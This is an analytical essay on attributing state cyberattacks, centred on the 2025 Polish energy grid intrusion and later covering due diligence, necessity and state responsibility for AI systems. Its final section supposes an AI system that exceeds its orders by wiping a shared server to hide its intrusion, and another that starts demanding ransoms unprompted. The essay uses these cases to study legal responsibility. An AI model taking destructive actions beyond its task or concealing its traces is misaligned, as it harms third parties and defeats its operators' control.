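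Investigators needed more than three months to explain what had happened at one smaller plant. Maintenance was under way there, so staff first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traced the intrusion to a wind farm. The hackers had moved from there through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its equipment.

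Press accounts of the damage differ. CERT Polska describes it as follows:

| Target | What the hackers did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled controllers and communications equipment | Grid operators lost contact with the sites, but generation continued |
| A plant that heats the homes of nearly 500,000 customers | Stole information over several months, then tried to wipe computers | Security software blocked the wiping |
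| A plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents | Stopped industrial controllers | A turbine and a water treatment system shut down briefly, but customers lost neither heat nor electricity |

They also attacked a manufacturing company with a different wiping program.

In the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, ministers described an attack that "failed" but could have left 500,000 people without electricity. "Failed" is too simple, since the hackers destroyed equipment and briefly stopped a turbine. The figure is also hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's conclusion that losing all 30 wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the power system. It is close to the number of heating customers at the larger plant. The British government may have had other information, but it didn't explain how it reached the number.

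### Which Russian agency?

CERT Polska connected the attacks to a known group mainly through the hijacked servers and Cisco routers that the hackers had used to route their traffic. The investigators used commercial records of internet traffic to find more hijacked devices with almost identical characteristics, then compared the whole set with networks that others had described. The set largely matched a network that Cisco and the FBI had attributed to Static Tundra, a group that other companies call Berserk Bear, Ghost Blizzard or Dragonfly.

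The group was known for its interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before. The investigators named the group but not a Russian agency. Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency* cites an FBI notice of August 2025 for the group's connection to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. American prosecutors had also made the connection in 2022, when they unsealed charges against three Centre 16 officers over earlier intrusions at energy companies.

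Two security companies named a different group. ESET, a Slovak company whose software had blocked the wiping program at an energy company, attributed the program with medium confidence to Sandworm, which is part of the GRU. In *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, the American company Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to Electrum, its name for a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

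ESET compared the program with one that Sandworm had used against a Ukrainian financial institution a month earlier. Both skipped certain folders and treated small files differently from large ones, and the hackers had spread both through similar scripts. ESET also pointed out that Sandworm often attacks energy companies, and said it knew of no other group that had recently used wiping programs in the EU. This last argument is rather weak, because it would count against any group carrying out its first destructive attack.

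CERT Polska examined the same program and found its resemblance to Sandworm's older tools too slight for attribution. The script that spread it used a Sandworm technique but shared no code with earlier Sandworm scripts. The other wiping program, from the manufacturing company, had no distinctive features, and the hackers had probably used an AI language model to write much of it. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

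CERT Polska's and ESET's accounts are compatible, since CERT Polska relied mostly on the network used to carry out the attack and ESET on the file-wiping program. ESET attributed only the wiping to Sandworm and acknowledged that another group might have broken in first. In Ukraine in 2025, it had seen one group break into networks and give Sandworm access to selected victims. Centre 16 could have obtained the access and the GRU supplied the malware, although nobody has published direct evidence that they cooperated.

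The attack would be legally attributable to Russia whether the FSB or the GRU carried it out, since both are state organs. The distinction would matter a great deal to a prosecutor who wanted to charge an officer, or to a government that had publicly named the wrong service.

### 13 July 2026

The EU and Britain blamed Centre 16 six and a half months after the attack. France, Poland and NATO published statements the same day, but the governments used different verbs.

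In EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, the EU's formal declaration, the High Representative "exposed" Centre 16 as the controller of several hacking groups, naming only the espionage group Turla. The declaration states as fact that Centre 16 sabotaged critical infrastructure in Poland, including "combined heating and power plants". It contains no likelihood term, no confidence level and no form of the word "attribute". But EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), an explanatory article, says the EU "publicly holds" Centre 16 responsible and calls this a coordinated attribution.

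Britain used the plainest language, announcing that "together with EU member states" it was attributing the attack on the grid to Centre 16. It credited the member states rather than the EU, which fits the rule that attribution is up to each member state. The magazine Holyrood reported that Britain also identified Centre 16 as the group known as Static Tundra, Berserk Bear and other names, a connection CERT Polska had not made itself.

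In the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026), France separately accused a particular unit of Centre 16 of spying on French targets, including email accounts at the armed forces ministry from 2017 and a defence research institute in February 2025. Five French agencies published a joint technical report the same day. France also wrote that the EU had "attributed" the wider attacks on behalf of all 27 members, although the EU's declaration does not use that verb.

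Poland, the victim, made the least direct attribution. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) welcomed the EU and NATO statements and reported what the EU's statement "indicates" about Centre 16. Poland went further than the others on law, describing the sanctions as a reaction to malicious actions "violating international law", but it didn't specify which rule Russia had broken. The EU only called on all states to respect international law, and France described Russia's conduct as contrary to the principles of a framework of norms.

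NATO made the weakest statement about who was responsible for particular attacks. Its *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) strongly condemned Russia's malicious cyber activities, but the full text, which Seawaves reproduces, mentions neither Centre 16 nor Poland. On the specific accusations, the allies "take note" of the British and EU statements. A year earlier they had "recognised" that four allies had attributed attacks to the GRU, which comes closer to agreement. The change to "take note" might reflect doubts about the evidence, one ally's political objections, or hurried drafting.

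The EU also borrowed from the law of state responsibility. Its declaration refers to criminals, hacktivists and companies linked to Russia, "including actors operating under its instructions, direction or control", which is almost exactly the wording of Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility. But "including" means that this description fits only some of them, and the EU didn't identify which. The explanatory article is even broader, adding groups that act "in support of" Russia's strategic objectives, although such support isn't enough under Article 8 to attribute their conduct to Russia.

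The sanctions make the day's announcements harder to interpret. The EU listed nine people and four entities, and Britain listed 24, but the EU did not add Centre 16 to its list, as OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* pointed out. CyberScoop's *Europe strikes out against Russia's Turla over espionage, 'destructive attacks'* (2026) summarised the day as action against Russian officials and others, combined with an accusation against the FSB over the grid, so a reader could easily suppose that the governments had sanctioned the people they blamed for the attack.

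The British announcement doesn't connect any of the 24 names to the Polish grid. It concentrates on senior GRU officers, a company that helped recruit hackers, people behind a password-stealing program, and staff of a Russian media company. The sanctions and the accusation over the grid therefore need separate evidence. Proof that a GRU commander directed cyber operations would not help show that the FSB attacked a power plant.

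Neither the EU's declaration nor the British announcement contains technical evidence about the grid, so CERT Polska's work remained the main public support for the attribution. The governments had probably seen more of that work than the public had. The EU wrote of heat and power "plants" in the plural, and France mentioned sabotage of a water treatment system. CERT Polska did not disclose the attack on the second plant, where a water treatment system had shut down, until 8 August, in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The plural alone is weak evidence, but the two details together suggest that Poland had briefed its partners before July.

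### What another signature is worth

Suppose that before anyone investigates, Borland is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the odds of guilt are 1 to 1. Arland's agency then concludes that Borland is responsible. Its analysts are known from experience to be nine times as likely to reach that conclusion about a guilty state as about an innocent one. Multiplying the starting odds by nine gives 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%.

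If an ally gathers separate evidence and reaches an equally good finding, the odds multiply again, to 81 to 1, and the chance of error falls from one in ten to roughly one in eighty. But if the ally's finding rests on the same source as Arland's, the two findings count as one, and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

In a middle case, the ally has no new evidence but reviews Arland's file critically. Suppose it would endorse every correct finding and reject half of the mistaken ones. Its endorsement is then twice as likely if Borland is guilty as if it is innocent, so the endorsement doubles the odds of Borland's guilt.

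| What the ally does | Combined odds | Probability that Borland is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches its own finding from separate evidence | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |
| Reviews Arland's file and would reject half of the mistakes | 18 to 1 | 94.7% |
| Repeats Arland's finding | 9 to 1 | 90% |

A long list of signatories therefore proves little unless readers know what each of them did. Most of the 27 EU members probably relied on what a few others had shared. If all 27 had independent findings of this quality, the odds against error would be far higher than any intelligence agency would claim.

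The public evidence in the Polish case consists of two main links. CERT Polska connected the attack to Static Tundra, partly by using Cisco's and the FBI's descriptions of the group's network. The FBI and American prosecutors connected the group to Centre 16. If the Russian services share hijacked routers, or if the FBI is wrong about who runs the group, every government that relied on those links made the same mistake. The British and other governments may well have their own secret evidence, but none said so. France's investigation seems to have been independent, but it concerned Turla's spying in France and doesn't show who attacked a Polish power plant.

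Two attributions can even rely on each other. Poland cited the EU's statement about Centre 16, while the EU must have depended heavily on Polish investigators for what had happened in Poland. Anyone who counted the two as separate confirmations would have counted some of the same evidence twice. The EU's reference to a "shared assessment" with Britain doesn't provide independent confirmation either, because it concerned the growing cooperation between Russia's services and criminals, not the attack on the grid.

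The security companies' disagreement about the group gives some support to the conclusion that Russia was responsible, because CERT Polska's network evidence and ESET's malware evidence are at least partly separate and both point to Russian services. Together they are weaker than two findings with odds of 9 to 1 each, since CERT Polska thought the malware evidence was weak. ESET's and Dragos's findings also shouldn't count as two full confirmations of Sandworm's role if both companies mainly recognised the same habits. A very skilled forger could also have imitated both the network and the malware.

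A joint statement has modest value as evidence even when the signatories add no new evidence, because an ally that knows of a good reason to doubt the accusation can refuse to sign. In the EU, a single refusal blocks the declaration. How much the lack of a refusal proves depends on how closely the members examined the accusation. A state with a small intelligence service may trust its larger partners, and a government with doubts may also keep them to itself for the sake of unity.

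Governments could make their statements much easier to assess by disclosing which of them had gathered their own evidence, and doing so would seldom endanger an informant. AA26-281A comes close to this by stating that its information came from FBI investigations. The advisory has ten signatories, but as far as the published evidence shows, only the FBI gathered its own evidence.

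## What the law offers when the act cannot be attributed to a state

Arland's accusation will fail as a legal claim if the hackers were criminals working for themselves, no matter how many allies sign it. Most ransomware gangs probably work for themselves, and so do many hacktivists, who break into systems for a political cause. But Arland may still have a claim against the country the hackers operate from, and in an emergency it may be able to act without identifying anyone.

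### What a state owes its neighbours

Due diligence is a state's duty to take feasible steps against serious harm to other states when it knows the harm is coming from its territory. Lawyers usually trace it to the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice wrote that every state is obliged "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights.

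Albania lost that case for failing to warn the two British warships, not for laying the mines. Its lookouts had reported the ships nearly two hours before the first mine exploded, so it had time to act. The Court later ordered it to pay £843,947 for the damage to the ships and the deaths and injuries among their crews. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) finds two conditions in the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action by it must have a real chance of preventing or reducing that harm.

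The Court reasoned the same way about the American embassy in Tehran. The students who seized it were not at first acting for Iran, but Iran had already broken its duty to protect the building. The authorities knew of the danger and had the means to help, but did not use them.

Rule 6 of Tallinn Manual 2.0 applies the duty of due diligence to cyber operations, and Rule 7 requires the state hosting an operation to take all feasible measures to end it. The *Corfu Channel* formula covers acts contrary to other states' rights, but lawyers disagree about whether private hackers can violate a state's sovereignty, as CCDCOE's *Scenario 05* notes. The Tallinn experts avoided that question by asking whether the operation would have been unlawful if the host state had carried it out.

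**Knowledge.** A warning from the victim that includes a server's address will usually be enough to show that a state knew of the activity. The UN's 2021 expert report refers to a state that is aware of the activity or "has been notified in good faith". The Tallinn experts, Austria, the Czech Republic and the African Union also include a state that should have known. It is unclear how much a government should notice, though nobody claims that it must watch all the traffic on its networks. The African Union would take account of a state's technical and financial resources, so a rich country with a large cyber agency would find it harder to plead ignorance than a poor one.

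Rule 6 sets the threshold of harm at "serious adverse consequences". Denmark excludes inconvenience and minor disruption. According to the national positions collected in CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, the Czech Republic would count serious non-physical harm, such as interference with hospitals, and Costa Rica names ransomware. China's 2021 wording is much broader, covering the use of a state's territory for activities that undermine "national security or interests". Read literally, it could oblige a government to close a website because another government found it threatening.

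Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so a state that takes feasible steps but fails to stop the operation has not breached it. Such steps might include police seizing a server or ordering a hosting company to disconnect it. Austria says that a state must at least inform the victim. Austria and Costa Rica also expect states to have some measures in place beforehand, such as a response team or laws against cybercrime, whereas the Tallinn experts rejected a general duty to prevent operations that nobody has yet begun to prepare.

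Some writers have proposed using due diligence as a test of attribution, so that a state that failed to stop an operation would be treated as having carried it out. Under the prevailing view, the failure is a separate and usually smaller wrong. The distinction can greatly affect compensation. Although Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice ordered no payment for the killings, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that Serbian efforts would have averted them. A state can therefore breach the duty even if its efforts might have failed, but the victim must prove that they would have worked to be compensated for the harm.

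### Does the duty bind in cyberspace?

States disagree about whether due diligence is a legal obligation in cyberspace or only good behaviour.

| View | Who has taken it |
|---|---|
| A binding duty | Australia, Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden, Switzerland and Thailand; the EU and the African Union in their common positions |
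| Not shown to be binding | Argentina, Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States |
| Position reserved | Canada, which writes of what a state "is expected" to do |

Chatham House counts Canada among the objectors. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) reports more precisely that Canada has put off the question for further study.

Objectors to a binding duty of due diligence point out that the UN's 2015 report lists it among voluntary norms. Britain infers from this that there isn't yet enough state practice to support a specific rule of customary law for cyberspace. But states can repeat an existing obligation in a voluntary document without abolishing it, and if the *Corfu Channel* rule is general, it applies to cyberspace without a separate rule.

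It is less clear whether that rule is general. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* notes that Albania had conceded the principle, so the Court never heard argument on it, and that the case concerned one established right, the innocent passage of ships. In 2007 the Court expressly declined to decide whether states have a general duty to prevent other people's breaches of international law. Environmental cases are of limited help. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, but it doesn't follow that the same rule covers malicious code. Of the more than 25 states that had called cyber due diligence binding by 2023, only Costa Rica and Norway relied on this principle of transboundary harm.

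*'Cyber Due Diligence'* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) describes a patchwork of protective obligations instead of one rule. On this approach, a state that denied any general duty might still have to act against hackers under, for example, human rights law or the law of war.

Many more states now consider the duty binding than before. Together, the African and European common positions cover about 80 UN members. The objectors include the United States and Britain, which host much of the world's internet infrastructure and would probably receive many of the warnings, so their reluctance may be partly practical. Their opposition also matters legally, because a customary rule needs general acceptance.

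The UN has not settled the disagreement. Gronke and Steinbrecher found that states in the working group that ended in 2025 couldn't agree on whether the duty was binding or on its precise limits. At the first substantive session of its successor in 2026, 33 states said due diligence still needed discussion. South Africa told the same meeting that states "should not" knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts, and that a state notified of harmful activity "must" therefore take reasonable steps, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). In moving from "should not" to "must", South Africa assumed that the duty is binding, which states have not agreed.

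The International Law Commission, which wrote the Articles on State Responsibility, took up due diligence in May 2025 and appointed one of its members, Penelope Ridings, to lead the work. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, told European legal advisers that the term sometimes means a duty in its own right and sometimes a standard for judging whether a state has met another duty. She traced the first meaning to older cases and noted that governments had revived it in their positions on cyber operations. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice called the standard "stringent" but did not explain what that requires beyond an ordinary standard.

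Members debated her first report in July 2026. One member, Oyarzábal (2026), asked in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* for a more robust analysis of when a state "ought to have known" of a danger. He also recalled that the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had given up its own study because it lacked a workable method. The first report was introductory, and the International Law Commission's guide to the topic, *Due diligence in international law*, still described it as work in progress at the end of May. The Commission finished its 2026 session on 30 July. Any text on due diligence is probably years away and, like the Articles, would not bind states by itself.

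### Necessity

Necessity excuses an otherwise unlawful act when that act is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. Unlike a countermeasure, necessity depends on the danger and not on who caused it, so the victim state can act without first finding out whether the hackers are a foreign army, a criminal gang or students.

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, which sailed under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began to spill its oil. Britain tried other remedies, then bombed the wreck to burn what was left. Liberia had done nothing wrong, and nobody protested. The International Law Commission later cited the case in its commentary on Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which sets out the conditions for the plea:

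- **The interest is essential.** The article contains no list. Hospitals and power supplies are strong candidates, while an online shop probably isn't one.
- **The peril is grave and imminent.** The state needs objective evidence of it, and a mere possibility is not enough.
- **The act is the only way to avert the peril.** If a lawful alternative exists, the state has to use it, even if it costs more or is less convenient.
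- **The act does not seriously impair an essential interest** of the state whose rights it affects, or of the international community.
- **The rule being broken does not rule out the plea.** Some treaties do so, especially treaties written for emergencies.
- **The state did not contribute to the situation.** A small contribution doesn't count, but a substantial one defeats the plea.

Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual applies the plea of necessity to cyber operations. According to Chatham House, several European states, the EU and Japan have accepted that the plea can apply in cyberspace. A state that relies on necessity must resume complying with its obligation when the danger has passed. Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility leaves open whether the state must compensate those it harmed.

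The conditions for pleading necessity are so strict that the plea rarely succeeds. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's claim that ecological danger had entitled it to abandon a Danube dam project it had agreed on with Czechoslovakia. The Court found the dangers too uncertain, thought Hungary had other ways to deal with them, and added that Hungary had helped bring the situation about. The plea is even harder to make in hacking cases, because a victim can often end the danger by disconnecting its own computers. Breaking into a foreign server is then not the only way to protect the essential interest, unless disconnecting would itself endanger that interest.

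The plea of necessity is easy to abuse because it requires no wrongdoer. In August 1914 the German chancellor justified the invasion of neutral Belgium by saying that necessity knows no law. Article 25 would not excuse an invasion today, since the Articles don't permit a plea of necessity for aggression, but the Tallinn experts could not agree whether necessity might excuse lesser uses of force. The state that acts is also the first to judge the danger, and a court can overrule that judgment only if the case comes before it.

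The greatest risk is to countries that had nothing to do with the attack. Criminals often rent or hijack servers abroad, and one of these may also hold a clinic's records. If Arland wipes it, the clinic's patients may suffer, although neither the clinic nor their government did anything wrong. The fourth condition limits this harm, but to meet it Arland must find out what else is on the server, and it may have little time to do so.

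### Self-defence against people no state controls

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a member, but doesn't specify that the attacker must be a state. Those who argue that the right covers attacks by non-state groups rely on this omission and on state practice. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council condemned them in a resolution that recognised the right of self-defence and did not blame a state. From 2014 the United States and several allies bombed Islamic State in Syria without Syria's consent. Some of them argued that a victim state may use force against attackers on another state's territory if that state is unwilling or unable to stop them.

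Opponents argue that bombing a group also means bombing the country it is in, and that if that country did not carry out the attack, its right to be free from force should still protect it. In 2004 the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state against another, but in 2005 it declined to decide whether self-defence also covered large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

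Governments also disagree, in their positions on cyber operations, about whether non-state actors can commit an armed attack by cyber means. Germany accepts that they can. Brazil's 2021 position is that an armed attack must be carried out by a state or be attributable to one. France generally takes Brazil's view but makes an exception for groups that resemble a state, as Islamic State did.

Some governments also question whether a cyber operation can be an armed attack. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that the UN working group reached no consensus on self-defence. Austria and South Africa affirmed the right to respond to a sufficiently grave cyber operation, while Cuba, Russia and Syria urged extreme caution. Even under the broadest view, the response must be necessary and proportionate, and the operation must cause harm comparable to that of a serious armed assault, which is far more than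 ordinary cybercrime causes.

A host state that is unwilling to stop hackers may also breach its duty of due diligence. That breach alone never justifies force, because countermeasures must be peaceful.

### Paying for harm without a wrongful act

In a few dangerous fields, states have agreed to pay for harm whether or not anyone broke the law. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim doesn't have to prove negligence. Launching states include any state that launches the object or procures its launch, and any state whose territory or facility is used. A state can therefore be liable for damage caused by a private company's satellite even if the company's conduct is not attributable to the state.

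On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on finding and removing the debris. It claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs such as wages that it would have paid anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and a little over a fifth of the total cost, without admitting liability. Canada's claim cited the treaty, but no court was involved, so the two states negotiated the amount.

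No similar treaty covers cyber operations, and one that covered criminals would be hard to write. States register satellites and know who launches them. Liability also gives governments a reason to license launches carefully and require insurance, but they can't impose such conditions on ransomware gangs, which don't apply for licences.

The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on the allocation of loss from hazardous activities cover a wider range of cases, such as a chemical plant that poisons a river shared with another country. Each state should ensure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation, normally by making the operator liable without proof of fault. Operators should carry insurance or other financial security, and if that runs out, the state should ensure that more money is available. Most of the cost falls on the business that created the risk, and the host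 state's main task is to set up the system.

The principles are not binding, and they fit hacking badly. They cover activities that international law doesn't prohibit but that carry a risk of significant physical harm, and operators who can be identified and insured. Costa Rica argues that the related duty to prevent transboundary harm extends to non-physical harm caused through computers. Even if other states agreed, victims would need a fund or a solvent operator to pay them.

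### Fifteen hospitals and two warnings

Jackdaw is an imaginary ransomware gang in Borland with no ties to the government. On a Monday it encrypts the records of nine hospitals in Arland, which turn ambulances away. Arland's investigators trace the attack to a server in Borland's second city. On Tuesday Arland sends Borland the server's address and its logs, and asks Borland to disconnect the machine. Borland doesn't reply. On Friday Arland warns it again, with evidence that Jackdaw is inside the networks of six more hospitals and intends to lock them on Sunday night. Borland ignores this too, and Jackdaw locks the networks as planned.

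The attacks are not attributable to Borland, which gave no instructions and had no control over the gang. But if due diligence is binding, Borland has probably broken it. It knew about the server from Tuesday, the hospital closures are serious harm, and its police had disconnected other gangs' servers earlier that year. Austria's national position gives a very similar example, in which ransomware hits a state's foreign ministry, the victim notifies the state where the gang operates, and that state refuses to investigate. In Austria's view, the refusal breaches the duty even though the victim can't attribute the attack.

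Borland doesn't owe Arland compensation for the initial closure of the nine hospitals, because it did not know about Jackdaw's plans on Monday. Arland has a much better claim for the other six, provided it can show that disconnecting the server would have stopped the second attack. If Jackdaw had a spare server ready in another country, Arland might win a declaration that Borland had broken the law but receive no money.

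Arland may also take countermeasures against Borland for its failure to act. France and Switzerland have said expressly that a breach of due diligence can justify them. Arland could suspend a payment it owes Borland until the police disconnect the server, as long as the suspension is proportionate to the harm caused by Borland's inaction. It is less clear that Arland could disable Jackdaw's server. According to Chatham House, some scholars would allow this because a countermeasure does not have to target the host government's own property. But if Arland had said in a position paper that due diligence isn't binding, it would have trouble explaining what wrong it was responding to.

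Arland can separately argue that necessity justifies disabling the server over the weekend, because it has evidence of an imminent attack on six hospitals. The plea is strong if the hospitals' intensive care units depend on the affected systems and nobody can remove the intruders in time, but it would fail if the hospitals could safely disconnect those systems and work on paper until Monday. The harm to the first nine hospitals does not support the plea, because disabling the server would not decrypt their records and might destroy the keys.

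Now suppose the server is in Corland, a third country that has received no warning. Corland has broken no duty, so Arland has no right to take a countermeasure against it. Necessity could still excuse disabling the server, but Arland would first have to ask Corland for help if there was time, since working with a cooperative government is a lawful alternative. Arland would also need to check what else the server was running.

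A missile strike on Jackdaw's office would be unlawful on Brazil's view of self-defence. It would almost certainly be unlawful on Germany's view too, because the closure of nine hospitals would be hard to describe as an armed attack. If dozens of patients died, some governments might call it an armed attack, but Arland would still have to show that force was necessary when disabling a server would be enough.

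The hospitals cannot rely on a liability treaty either. If Borland does not compensate them for its inaction, their remaining options are to sue a gang whose members they may be unable to name, or to claim on their insurance.

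## When a state's own AI system carries out the operation

If Borland's military intelligence service orders an AI system to wipe Arland's land registry, and the system does so, the wiping is Borland's act. The officers who gave the order belong to a state organ, and under Article 4 it makes no difference whether they typed the commands themselves or left that to software. The case is harder when a system does something its operators neither ordered nor expected. Most lawyers who have written about this would still hold the state responsible, but they disagree about why.

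### The system as a tool

Samuli Haataja takes the simplest view in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), treating an autonomous system as a tool that pursues a goal without direct or real-time human control. People control it in advance, when they program it and switch it on. Stuxnet worked this way. The Iranian plant's computers were not connected to the internet, so the attackers could not steer the program once it was inside, but they had already decided what it would look for and do.

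On this view, the attribution rules need no changes. Anything that officials do to buy, design, program or launch the system is the state's conduct under Article 4. If a state instructs a company to attack a particular plant, the company programs those instructions into the software, so Article 8 applies as usual. A state that had effective control of the company when the company released the system doesn't lose that control just because nobody watches the system afterwards.

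The exceptions depend on what people do. Haataja imagines an official who secretly alters Stuxnet so that it also disrupts an Iranian firm competing with the official's family business. A purely private act would not be attributable to the state. But a victim who found that the attack used the state's usual servers would have good reason to think the act was official.

A state is responsible for its wrongful acts, including those that involve AI. This general principle is not controversial, and Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) restated it in a July analysis of autonomous weapons.

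Haataja's argument that software cannot act contrary to its programming, and so must serve the goal people gave it, was true of Stuxnet but does not hold for modern language models. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written line by line, so it can disregard an instruction while its code runs exactly as designed. Showing that the code ran as designed therefore reveals little about whether the model followed its orders. This hardly matters when state officers launch the system, because their decision to launch it is already the state's conduct, but it matters more when a contractor launches it.

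### Conduct that nobody ordered

Suppose Borland's intelligence service only wants to read Arland's files on the gas contract. An officer gives an AI system that goal and a way into the finance ministry's network. The system finds that the ministry shares a server with the land registry, and wipes the server to remove traces of its intrusion. Nobody told it to do this or expected it to.

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, approaches such cases in four steps:

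1. A state cannot act by itself, so attribution requires conduct by human beings.
2. That conduct must have caused the breach of international law, or helped to cause it.
3. The more a system operates on its own, the less its operator's conduct contributes to the result.
4. Attribution may therefore have to rest on other people, such as the officials who chose the system and decided where to use it.

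Boutin then applies this to four kinds of system.

| How the system works | Whose conduct links the state to the result |
|---|---|
| An operator directs it and can see what it is doing | The operator's |
| It runs by itself once activated, within set limits, like some air defences | That of the officials who deployed it and set the limits |
| It recommends actions, which an operator approves | The operator's if the approval is a real check, otherwise that of the officials who adopted the system |
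| It develops beyond human control, which remains hypothetical | Possibly nobody's |

For the last kind, Boutin suggests that the system itself might count as acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, within the meaning of Article 8. She is uneasy about this because it treats the software as an independent agent, but she concludes that AI leaves no gap in state responsibility. Rohit Gupta is therefore wrong to say, in the Verfassungsblog essay *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), that she absolves the state in this case.

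Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, accepts Boutin's first step and rejects the second. Roberto Ago, who drafted the original attribution rules, wrote that attribution has nothing to do with natural causality. The official commentary likewise bases attribution on criteria set by international law, not merely on a factual chain of cause and effect. Attribution depends on people having acted to perform a function of the state. If soldiers launch an attack, the attack is the state's act, including anything the weapon does that they did not intend.

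Gaeta also finds Boutin's reasoning inconsistent. In the second and third cases, Boutin accepts that deciding to use the system is a sufficient cause of the harm. Somebody also decided to use the system in the fourth case, so it's unclear why the same reasoning wouldn't apply. And if states could avoid responsibility for whatever their software did unexpectedly, they could do so most easily by using the least predictable weapons.

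Gupta agrees that causation is the wrong basis, and Gaeta's reading of the drafting history is persuasive. But the argument concerns weapons on a battlefield, where it is usually clear what counts as one attack. A cyber operation may have no clear boundary. An AI system with a broad goal might work for weeks and enter dozens of networks, and Borland could argue that it launched a search for files, not an attack on a registry. That argument is weak here, since the system wiped the server to conceal the search. It would be stronger if someone outside the service had taken over the system and given it a new target.

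### Whether Article 7 can reach a machine

Article 7 covers organs that exceed their authority or disobey orders, so it seems to fit this problem. Boutin suggests that it could apply to an AI system that counted as an agent of the state under Article 8. Gaeta points out that this is a mistake, because Article 7 doesn't extend to conduct attributable only under Article 8.

When an official uses an AI system, Article 7 concerns the official's authority, not the system's behaviour. If the Borlandian officer had orders only to copy files and also told the system to wipe the server, the officer exceeded those orders, but the wiping would still be Borland's act under Article 7. In the original story, the officer obeyed every order, so Article 7 isn't needed because launching the operation was already Borland's conduct under Article 4.

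Article 7 could apply to the machine only if the machine were itself an organ or a body with public authority. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, proposes treating future weapons that could change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework as state agents, and applying the rules for organs to them with any necessary adjustments. She relies on a 1949 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations broadly, as any person through whom the organization acts. She says that this is a proposal for new law, and that existing law would already make the state responsible through the commander who used the weapon.

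Pacholska wants the change out of fairness to that commander. She argues that as long as the state's responsibility depends on the commander's wrongful conduct, the commander would have to face disciplinary or criminal charges even if a well-tested weapon malfunctioned. But as she notes, a state can be responsible for an official's act without any finding that the official was at fault. A government could accept responsibility without charging the commander, so the change may not be necessary.

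Gupta objects that the Articles use words like "organ" and "entity" to identify the human beings behind an act. Haataja reads "entity" more broadly, and considers what would happen if a state gave its software legal personality to avoid responsibility for it. This would fail because software that depended completely on the state would count as its organ whatever domestic law called it, and software with public powers would fall under Article 5. Gaeta mentions an earlier proposal to identify official software by requiring signatures or watermarks in its code, but an intelligence service that wants to deny an operation is unlikely to comply.

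The system's unexpected behaviour might change the result only when the state uses contractors. Since Article 7 doesn't cover people who merely follow a state's instructions, the state is responsible only for acts incidental to the task it gave them. Haataja imagines a state telling a company to disrupt one country's uranium plant. If the company's AI system also damages a plant in a third country, he would still attribute the damage to the state, because the system was carrying out the same mission. If the company had also programmed the system to demand ransoms, he would not attribute those demands to the state.

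The difficult case is a system that starts demanding ransoms without anyone telling it to. Haataja's premise about programming would make the demands incidental to the mission by definition. Without that premise, a court would have to decide whether they had anything to do with the task, much as it would for a disobedient employee's conduct.

### An attributable act may still be lawful

Whether an AI system's act was intended often matters more for deciding if a state broke the law than for attributing the act to the state. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) reviews the main rules that a cyber operation might violate. These rules lead to different conclusions about the accidental wiping of the land registry.

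| Rule | Does it require intention? | The accidental wiping |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the use of force | No, it depends on scale and effects | Probably no breach, because there was no physical damage |
| Respect for sovereignty | No | A breach if the disruption was serious enough, but never on the British view |
| Ban on intervention | Yes, an intention to coerce | No breach if Borland only wanted to read files |

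A government that shares Britain's view of sovereignty could therefore prove that Borland's system wiped its registry and still have no right to take countermeasures. The answer would change if Borland had sent the system to force Arland to accept the gas contract. Haataja considers the state's purpose in using the system, not whether it intended each technical effect, so the operation would be an intervention even if the system disabled a database Borland had not meant to target.

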